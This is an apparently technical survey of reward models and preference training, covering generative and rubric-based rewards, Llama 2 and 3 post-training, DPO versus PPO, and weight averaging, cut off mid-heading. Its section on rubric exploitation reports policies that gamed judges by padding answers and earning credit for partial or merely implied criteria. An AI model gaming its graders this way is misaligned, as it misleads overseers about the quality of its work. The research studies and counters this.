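A generative reward model keeps a language model's usual output layer and writes its judgement as text, from which a program reads the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, whose main version starts from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. To judge a set of responses, it does the following:

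1. It reads the prompt and all the responses.
2. It writes principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt.
3. It writes a critique of the responses based on those principles.
4. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

A model's verdicts depend partly on its principles, and it can choose poor ones. In a preliminary test on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the untrained Gemma model was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o that had led to correct verdicts. The last figure shows how much good principles could help, but selecting them required the correct labels, which a model working unaided would not have.

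Training has two stages. In the SFT stage, the team samples several judgements of each set of responses and keeps those that give the highest score to the response labelled best. It drops sets that the model always judges correctly, because they are too easy. For each hard set, it also samples a judgement with the correct answer in the prompt, but these judgements sometimes skip the reasoning.

The next stage uses GRPO. A judgement earns +1 if the response labelled best gets a strictly higher score than every other response, and −1 otherwise. This is a rule check on the reward model itself, with the preference label as the known answer. A generative reward model trained this way depends on the same kind of labels as a scalar reward model, which outputs a number directly, so it also learns from any errors in those labels.

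Developers can improve the scores by sampling several judgements and adding up the scores they give. Suppose three judgements give response A scores of 8, 6 and 7, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 5. A wins by 21 to 19, although one judgement preferred B. Repeating a scalar model's calculation would give the same number each time. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model to predict which judgements are correct, so that they could discard the lower-rated half before adding up the scores.

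They compared DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model trained from the same base on compatible data. PPE and RMB are two further tests for reward models, and PPE has separate parts for people's preferences and for tasks with checkable answers:

| | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
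| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, the generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, leads the scalar model by only 1.3 points overall and is worse on both parts of PPE. It doesn't catch up on PPE even with 32 judgements and the second reward model. Its advantage comes from RewardBench and RMB, so a different choice of tests could reverse the ranking. Its deficit on checkable answers may matter less in practice, since developers can often check those with rules.

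The generative model also takes much more compute to run, because it writes each judgement one token at a time and the best result requires 32 judgements. That result relies on a learned score as well, because the second reward model is a scalar model.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If only the verdict earns a reward, a model can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and then invent criteria to justify the choice. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in a generative reward model that compares two responses. The model lists their differences and marks each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (such as unrequested formatting). It turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and picks a winner.

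A much larger language model made the training examples by carrying out these steps separately. When it wrote the criteria, it saw the list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to a response it favoured. The team discarded any example whose verdict disagreed with the preference label or whose quotations didn't appear in the responses. They trained the reward model with SFT on 50,000 examples, then with GRPO on 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly only some of the time.

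The reward in this stage is the verdict score, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, multiplied by a measure of how much of the larger model's evidence the judgement recovers. If that evidence has four points and the judgement fully matches three, the reward for a correct verdict is 0.75. Each claim can match only one point, and extra claims don't count, so the model can't gain by being vague or by listing every possible difference.

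Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which uses differences in style as distractors. The full reward raised accuracy to 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. It also reduced the share of correct verdicts without matching evidence from 21.6% with the verdict-only reward to 5.1%. This is less surprising because the training rewarded matching evidence directly.

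The two accuracies average 81.1%, which Chen and colleagues compare with 79.6% for the strongest proprietary judge, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the method fares against recent models. The method's higher average comes entirely from RM-Bench, since on RewardBench alone GPT-4o scores 86.7% and ArmoRM, a scalar model of similar size, scores 90.4%.

They also used several reward models to label preference pairs for DPO. The policy's average win rate over three measures rose from 40.3% to 48.7% with labels from their 8-billion-parameter model, and to 47.1% with labels from a scalar Skywork model. The 1.6-point gain over the scalar model may not justify the extra compute, since each written judgement can run to thousands of tokens.

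Comparing responses in pairs is also awkward for rejection sampling. To choose the best of 30 responses, a scalar model computes 30 scores. A pairwise model needs at least 29 comparisons in a knockout, where one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. Comparing every pair takes 435 comparisons.

### Rubrics as rewards

With a generative reward model, the criteria usually change each time it writes a judgement. Developers can instead write a rubric for each prompt before training and have a language model check every response against it. The rubrics used by Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

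reward = (sum of the weights of satisfied items) / (sum of all weights).

The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose a medical question has one item of each kind, and a response satisfies the essential item and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two. It earns 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. An ordinary rule check is a rubric with one item that a program can verify.

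In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better, but it is harder to see where the score came from. Compared with a judge that scores responses without a rubric, it gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

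Much of this improvement may come from the information behind the rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which the plain judge didn't see. In a smaller experiment, policies trained with different rewards got these scores on HealthBench:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
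| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone gave about two-thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, and combining the two added about four more points. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

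### How policies exploit rubrics

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in those experiments, both during training and in the HealthBench evaluation. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from responses that score higher with this judge without being better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training policies with one judge and grading them with a panel of three stronger models.

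Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions:

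- They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of cases). For example, the criterion might ask for a drug and its dose, while the response gives only the drug.
- They gave credit for something the response implied or left out (34.6%).
- They accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

A real judge may have several biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge to see when exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks exploitation by counting the criteria that the training judge accepts but a second, stronger judge does not.

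A better judge reduces the harm but can't prevent it if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three-model panel to compare the policy trained on medical prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's responses were more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). Overall quality fell by 0.95 points on medical prompts and 0.31 on science prompts, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge.

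The remaining decline probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and only 8.6% on verifying facts or avoiding faults. A rubric can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could be wrong or padded, so a policy can raise its score by adding material. The evidence for this is correlational, and the team trained each configuration only once. The panel consists of language models, which may share some of the training judge's mistakes.

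### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training the policy. In their example, a rubric asks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, finds and repairs these omissions in rounds:

1. One language model writes a response that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious fault.
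2. A verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The verifier checks that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. Judging with RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.09% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written in one step and 73.97% for the best competing method. The attacks seem to matter, because the average was 71.69% when a model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty response. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

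Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with each kind of rubric, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The best competing method led slightly on the other two, which were raw win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After a correction for length on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, RubricArmor led by 33.64% to 31.89%. This suggests that its rubrics encourage less padding, but it is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking because the team did not measure how often the policies exploited the rubrics.

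RubricArmor can add a missing criterion, but if the judge used in training accepts a response that meets only half of it, the policy can still exploit that mistake. The method also relies on a language model to confirm each fault. If that model is wrong, the revised rubric may penalise good responses throughout training.

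## Using the scores to build the fine-tuned model

Developers who use rubrics and rule checks mostly feed the results into reinforcement learning. The Llama Team used its reward model less directly, to choose which responses the policy would learn to imitate.

### One prompt through a round of Llama 3

Suppose an annotator has asked for a Python function that merges overlapping date ranges and has picked the better of two answers. The comparison goes into the reward model's training data. The Llama Team then reuses the prompt, without the annotator, to sample 10 to 30 new responses. These usually come from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but the team can use a specialised checkpoint where one is stronger. For coding prompts, it uses the code expert.

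In later rounds, the team also added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, to steer responses towards a style that suits the capability. In the team's published coding example, the program written with a system prompt has helpful comments and clearer variable names, and uses less memory.

The reward model scores all the responses and the team keeps the highest-scoring one. For languages other than English, the team first checks that the responses match the language and script of the prompt, so that a question in Hindi typed in Latin letters doesn't get an answer in Devanagari. For code, earlier versions of Llama 3 then give the winning response one point for correctness and one for style, and the team keeps only responses with both points. This filter initially lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many of the hard prompts, so the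 team revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until those responses earned both points.

The team fine-tunes the pre-trained checkpoint on the remaining winners, together with synthetic examples and a little human-curated data. The loss covers only the response tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

The reward model selected much more of this data for some capabilities than for others. Only 18.8% of the multilingual fine-tuning data came from rejection sampling. Another 44.2% came from existing language datasets, 34.6% was translated reasoning problems, and people wrote the remaining 2.4%. For code, the team generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples. About a million of these had to pass automatic checks for errors and unit tests that Llama 3 wrote.

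Such checks were necessary. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding answers did not help, and could make it worse, until the team added feedback from running the code. A model's own responses are probably most useful for training when there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. For open-ended requests, the reward model has to make that distinction.

### What the policy learns from the scores

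In this design, the reward model's scores don't appear in the SFT or DPO loss, so the reward model supplies no gradient to the policy. It affects the policy only by selecting the training data. If the best response scores 4.0 and the runner-up 3.9, the policy gets the same training example as if the runner-up had scored −2. SFT also doesn't use the 9 to 29 lower-scoring responses.

This loses information, but it makes the method robust in some ways. An arbitrary offset in the scores does no harm. If the reward model makes a mistake, the response added to the training data is still one that the sampled checkpoint might have written, whereas under PPO the policy could keep moving towards whatever caused the mistake.

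The DPO stage doesn't use the reward model at all. Its loss for each pair that people labelled is

−log σ(β[Δ_c − Δ_r]),

where Δ_c is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and Δ_r is the same for the rejected one. This is the ranking loss for reward models, with β times the change in log-probability in place of the score.

Llama 3 used β = 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the term inside σ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the loss treats the policy as predicting the annotator's choice with a probability of 73%. Over 284 tokens, the average length in Llama 3's comparisons, a rise of 5 nats makes each token only about 1.8% more probable. With β = 0.5, a total difference of 2 nats instead of 10 would give the same prediction, so a smaller β generally lets the policy move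 further from the reference model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by 15, even though the policy would be less likely to write the chosen response. The Llama Team therefore added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, multiplied by 0.2, to the loss. This term penalises the policy for making the chosen response less probable, and the team found that it also helped to preserve correct formatting.

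The extra term may not always be necessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from it on mathematics problems when they generated new responses during DPO training. The probabilities of their chosen responses didn't fall much even without it.

The Llama Team also excluded special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probabilities up and down at once. When the team left them in, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

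### Why DPO gets mainly the latest comparisons

The Llama Team trained the reward model on all its comparisons but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO, because reward-model training and DPO use comparisons differently.

The Llama Team found too many apologies in its early data. Suppose that in an early round, an annotator preferred a correct but very apologetic answer to a wrong one. That pair is still useful to the reward model, which has to score many kinds of response and can learn from it that correct answers should score higher than wrong ones. Other pairs can teach it that apologies add nothing. But DPO would make the policy more likely to write the apologetic answer. It would also train the policy to make the wrong answer less likely, even if the policy had stopped making that mistake several rounds ago.

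*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also warns that DPO on a fixed dataset can reinforce undesirable behaviour in the model that wrote the responses. In their work on Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues got better average results from DPO when some of the responses came from the model they were about to train than when all of them came from other models, which is some evidence that the source of the responses matters.

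Using only recent pairs leaves less data, which could be a problem for capabilities with few comparisons. Multilingual prompts accounted for about 5% of Llama 3's comparisons overall, so a single batch might contain few in any one language.

### Filtering the data by score

The Llama Team also used the reward model to remove weak examples from the fine-tuning data. It counted an example as high quality if the reward model's score was in the top quarter. The team combined this with a second test, in which it prompted Llama 3 to rate each example and passed only those with full marks. General English examples could get up to three points, for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples up to two, for finding bugs and meeting the user's intention.

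The two tests often disagreed, and the team kept data that passed either one. The team found that this gave the best recall on an internal test set, meaning it caught the largest share of the good examples. That is partly true by definition, since accepting data that passes either test can't catch fewer good examples than using one test alone. This approach also lets more bad examples through. If 40% of the data got full marks from Llama 3 and the tests were independent, 55% would pass at least one.

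The team also used the scores to choose which near-duplicates to keep. It grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down each group, keeping a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to those already kept.

Keeping only the examples above a cut-off, such as the top quarter, is riskier than picking the best of several responses to the same prompt, because scores from different prompts may not share a zero point. Suppose 80% of the examples are chat, 20% are code, and the two sets are equally good. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but an arbitrary offset puts the average for code 1.5 points lower. The top quarter of the combined data would then include about 31% of the chat examples and only 2% of the code examples.

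Developers can avoid this by taking the top quarter within each capability. The Llama Team could have done so, since it had already sorted its data by topic, but it doesn't say whether it did. Its second test would have given some protection, since coding examples could still pass on Llama 3's ratings. Even within one capability, responses to hard prompts tend to be worse, so a strict filter can leave a dataset that is clean but too easy, as the team found when it filtered code for correctness and style.

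Careful filtering by score can still make a dataset smaller and better. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes UltraMix, a collection of DPO pairs selected from public datasets by reward and quality. Policies trained on UltraMix did better across a range of benchmarks than policies trained on larger individual datasets.

### Llama 2's rejection sampling and PPO

Meta had used the reward scores more directly a year earlier, when Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with human feedback. Until the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling. After that, they applied PPO to the checkpoint from rejection sampling and then sampled again.

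The team sampled only from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones to imitate its best responses. With more samples per prompt, the highest score rises while the median stays about the same, so there is more to gain from picking the best response. The samples also have to vary, which developers control with the temperature setting. The best temperature changed as the model improved, so the team had to keep adjusting it.

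Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it tries many responses to each prompt, while PPO tries only one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy as it goes, so later responses benefit from what the policy has already learned, whereas rejection sampling draws all its responses from the same fixed model. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds makes the two methods more alike.

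The reward for PPO was

R = R_c − β × KL,

where R_c is the rescaled combination of the helpfulness and safety scores, and KL is the divergence from the original policy. If the rescaled scores have a standard deviation of 1, then with β = 0.005, the value for the two larger models, moving 200 nats from the original policy costs as much as one standard deviation of reward. The penalty is therefore weak for small changes, though it adds up over a long run. Touvron and colleagues found that it made training more stable and reduced reward hacking.

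PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds per iteration. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours.

### A regression in rhyming verse

For the early versions, Touvron and colleagues trained each new model only on samples from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but some capabilities got worse. The third version, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines for poems.

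The regression probably happened because each new version started again from the base model, so a skill could carry over only through the training examples. If the previous version's samples contained few good rhymes, the next version had little to learn from. The team then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem and brought considerable improvements. It published no figures, and it had noticed the regression by reading the model's responses.

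Llama 3 could have had the same problem, because it also started from the pre-trained checkpoint in each round. The Llama Team adjusted the data mix every round to do well on many benchmarks, which should protect any capability that a benchmark measures. A skill outside those benchmarks, such as rhyming, could still get worse without anyone noticing.

### Why Meta chose DPO, and how it compares with PPO

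The Llama Team preferred DPO to PPO because DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at instruction following, but they published no figures for the comparison.

There is strong evidence that DPO needs less compute than PPO. PPO has to generate new responses throughout training, and it needs a reward model and usually a value model. When Lambert and colleagues compared the two methods while developing Tülu 3, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's average score was slightly lower. Lambert and colleagues thought PPO might do better with more work, because they had trained the reward model only once and hadn't tuned it.

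The evidence on quality is more mixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods by training a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five labelled datasets. PPO was better by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. The two almost tied in instruction following, where Meta found DPO particularly strong. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method, as DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

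One theoretical argument for PPO is that DPO's loss only covers the responses in its pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a toy example with three possible responses, where the reference model never writes the third. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that writes the preferred response 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time, because no pair includes the third. PPO's KL penalty rules this out. In a real model, new comparisons in the next round could correct such a shift, but it would go undetected in the current round.

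*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests another reason why a separate reward model can help, even though it learns from the same pairs. For many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good response than to write one. A reward model therefore has a simpler task to learn, and reinforcement learning can then search among policies whose responses it scores highly.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that PPO doesn't always outperform DPO in theory either. Which one does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the ideal solution. They also construct a case where only a few features determine the true reward, and learning a separate reward model takes far fewer comparisons than DPO.

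### Whether the responses are fresh

PPO and DPO use different losses, and ordinary DPO, unlike PPO, trains on a fixed set of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these two differences by running DPO while varying how recently the responses were generated. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. For chat prompts, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preference pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers.

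Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO updated the model that writes the responses every few training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. The researchers compared these with GRPO:

| Training method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
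| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. Their advantage therefore seems to come mostly from fresh responses rather than the choice of loss. Llama 3's six rounds of new comparisons presumably captured some of this benefit, but its policy changed a great deal between rounds.

The experiment also shows that training a model on one capability can weaken another. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the MATH500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chat and mathematics together, scoring chat with the reward model and mathematics with the program, the model reached 57.3 on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena Hard. The Arena Hard score is higher than with chat training alone, but the combined run used many more chat prompts and could train for longer.

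Fresh responses help only if the reward model can judge them. *CroCo* (2026) reports that, for Danish, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points on average, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. The suggested explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the biases of a reward model from another developer. In offline DPO, the reward model only labels a fixed set of responses, so the policy cannot search for the reward model's mistakes. The differences are small, but they suggest that Llama 3's cautious use of scores may suit languages that its reward model had seen little of.

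Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for length, came last of the main methods at 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, with DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. GRPO wasn't tested at that size, so it is unclear whether the advantage of fresh responses persists. Formatting also affected the rankings, because the scoring rejected correct answers in the wrong format.

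Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better than the original, so it is hard to recommend a variant in general. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests SimPO as the default for most developers, but SimPO was the only version that did significantly worse than DPO in Li's test.

### What open projects do now

Recent open projects tend to use DPO for preferences and reinforcement learning only for rule checks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same training order in Tülu 3 and the newer Olmo 3, with the rule checks last.

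The pairs have changed more than the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating a stronger model's responses had stopped helping, but that the same responses were still useful when paired with much worse ones. The developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. These pairs need neither annotators nor a reward model, because the developers assume that the larger model's response is better. A GPT model judged the responses in another 125,000 pairs, about half of the total. The Olmo developers wanted a clear gap in quality between the two responses, as did the Llama Team, which discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality.

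*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the same kind of pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. At first, the model did worse on benchmarks after DPO than after SFT, although the same recipe had not caused a drop in an ordinary network. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the parts, because they had set these up for the higher learning rates of earlier training. After they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning.

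## Averaging and merging weights

Developers usually train a reward model or a policy several times, with different data mixtures and learning rates, and normally keep only the best run. The Llama Team instead averaged each weight across such runs, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

Developers average model weights for several purposes. Averaging reward models should make the scores depend less on the randomness of any one training run. Merging a reward model with a language model fine-tuned on mathematics may give the reward model knowledge that the preference pairs lack. Averaging policies trained on different rewards can combine what they learned.

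### When averaging works

Averaging two networks sounds like it should produce nonsense, and often it does. Consider a tiny network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs

max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

The network should return the absolute value of x, so inputs of 1 and −1 should both give 1. The weights (1, −1) do this perfectly, because the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) work equally well, with the roles swapped.

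| | Weights | Output for 1 | Output for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, from scratch | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Run B, from scratch | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Run C, fine-tuned from A | (1.1, −0.8) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Run D, fine-tuned from A | (0.9, −1.2) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Average of C and D | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B are both perfect, but their average always outputs zero because it mixes weights that serve different functions. In models C and D, matching weights inherited the same functions, so their average still works. It is better than either model because their errors point in opposite directions, though in practice errors cancel only partly.

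The usual measure of this is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus their average loss. With squared error, the barrier is 1 between A and B, and 0 between C and D. Two models with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity.

To be linearly connected, models need to share some training as well as their initial random weights, according to Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) in *WARM*. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) cites earlier work on large image networks, in which runs that shared their first passes over the data were linearly connected. Fine-tuned language models share far more than that, because pre-training accounts for nearly all of their training.

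*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes another common way to get linear connectivity: reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. For example, swapping B's two units turns it into A. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) does this for separately trained networks and finds that it works late in training but not early on. With language models, it is easier to start both models from the same checkpoint.

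Another explanation for why fine-tuned models average well is that if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the output changes roughly in proportion. The averaged model's score for a response is then close to the average of the individual models' scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) supports this for value models that steer a policy while it generates text. On the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, merged value models gave almost the same results as running the individual models separately and combining their predictions.

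### What Llama 3's developers averaged

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the averaging of reward, SFT and DPO models in one sentence, and does not give the number of models, their weights in the average, or the size of any gain.

The team also produced the final pre-trained model by averaging checkpoints from the end of pre-training, while the learning rate was falling to zero. The reward model therefore starts from an average of checkpoints from a single run.

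The reward models and the SFT models were well suited to averaging because they all started from a pre-trained checkpoint. Averaging also added little work, since the team had to run the experiments anyway to choose its settings. It may be particularly useful for a reward model that covers several capabilities. If one data mixture produces better scores for code and another for chat, averaging the two models gives a compromise without another training run. But without measurements, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the compromise was better than the best single model.

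### Averaging reward models with each other

WARM, which stands for weight averaged reward models, comes from Google DeepMind and has published measurements. The method works as follows:

1. Take one pre-trained language model and fine-tune it with SFT, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Add an output layer and fit only that layer at first. A random output layer could distort what the network has already learned.
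3. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs, but vary the order of the pairs, the learning rate, the dropout rate (how often training randomly switches units off) and the SFT checkpoint.
4. Average the weights equally.

Step 3 is a balancing act, since identical models would gain nothing from averaging and very different ones might not be connected.

The team tested this on summaries of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The preference labels came from a large PaLM language model instead of people. The reward models were small PaLM models, and the policies trained with reinforcement learning were somewhat larger. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Both runs used the usual KL penalty.

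That figure shows the method at its best, because the winning policy had the highest win rate against the SFT model, 99.8%, of all the policies the team trained. The judge was the same PaLM model that had labelled the training pairs, so the 79.4% measures agreement with that model, not with people. If the model rated long summaries higher, for example, a policy that learned to write them would score better.

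The team also scored the policies with a larger reward model that was not used in their training. During training this score rose and later fell, a sign of over-optimisation. Averaging more reward models delayed the fall, and averaging even two worked better than combining the scores of two separate models. Going from six models to ten delayed the fall further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were each less accurate.

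### Resistance to wrong labels

Averaging the weights of several reward models approximates averaging their scores, but takes less compute because only one model has to run. WARM claims that weight averaging is also more robust to wrong labels, because it suppresses patterns that only some runs have learned.

They treat a reward model as two parts, a network that detects features of a response and an output layer that turns each feature into points. Suppose one training run learns to use a feature, so its detector and output weight are both 1, and a second run ignores the feature, so both are 0. The feature adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the first model's score and nothing to the second's, so averaging the scores gives 0.5. Averaging the weights makes the detector and output weight 0.5 each, so the feature adds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

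When developers combine many runs, a feature that a run learns with probability p contributes in proportion to p if they average the scores, and to p² if they average the weights. Suppose 90% of runs learn that accurate summaries are better, and 20% learn a quirk that happens to fit the wrong labels. The quirk has 22% as much influence as accuracy in the averaged scores (0.2 / 0.9), but only 5% in the averaged weights (0.04 / 0.81).

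To test this, the team swapped 25% of the training labels. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than averaged scores did, and it ranked summaries from unfamiliar policies more accurately. Both results fit the prediction, but the gain on unfamiliar summaries was less than one percentage point. The formula also rests on strong assumptions, including that features are entirely separate and that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all.

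The swapped labels were random. If annotators instead consistently prefer longer answers, nearly every run will learn to reward length, so p will be close to 1 and averaging will preserve the bias. Ramé and colleagues use length as an example of this limitation.

By the same argument, averaging weights could also suppress useful features in a reward model that covers several capabilities. Such a feature may have a low p because few comparisons involve it. If only a third of the runs learn to detect an overly familiar form of address in Hindi, averaging the weights would cut that feature's influence to a ninth of its full value, while averaging the scores would cut it to a third. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, and WARM's experiments covered only summarisation.

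### A later comparison with WARM

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, propose getting the variety from inside one network. They copy certain layers of an SFT checkpoint eight times to form "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router picks a few of the others. After training this network on preference pairs, they merge the experts back into an ordinary network. They give the always-on expert a fixed weight of 0.75 and use 1,000 preference pairs to learn how to divide the remaining 0.25 among the others.

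In PPO tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the scores of a 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward. Policies trained with the merged model generally reached higher gold rewards than policies trained with WARM when the router picked four or six experts per token, but the gold reward still fell after its peak. Merging didn't always help. With six experts per token, the merged version reached a higher peak and then declined, while the gold reward with the unmerged version mostly kept rising.

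This is fairly weak evidence against WARM. The WARM model in the comparison averaged three reward models that differed in learning rate, without the different SFT starting points. The reward models were also poor. An ordinary reward model built on the same 1.1-billion-parameter base was right on only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model reached 57.6%. Averaging may behave differently when the individual models are good.

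### Merging a reward model with a language model

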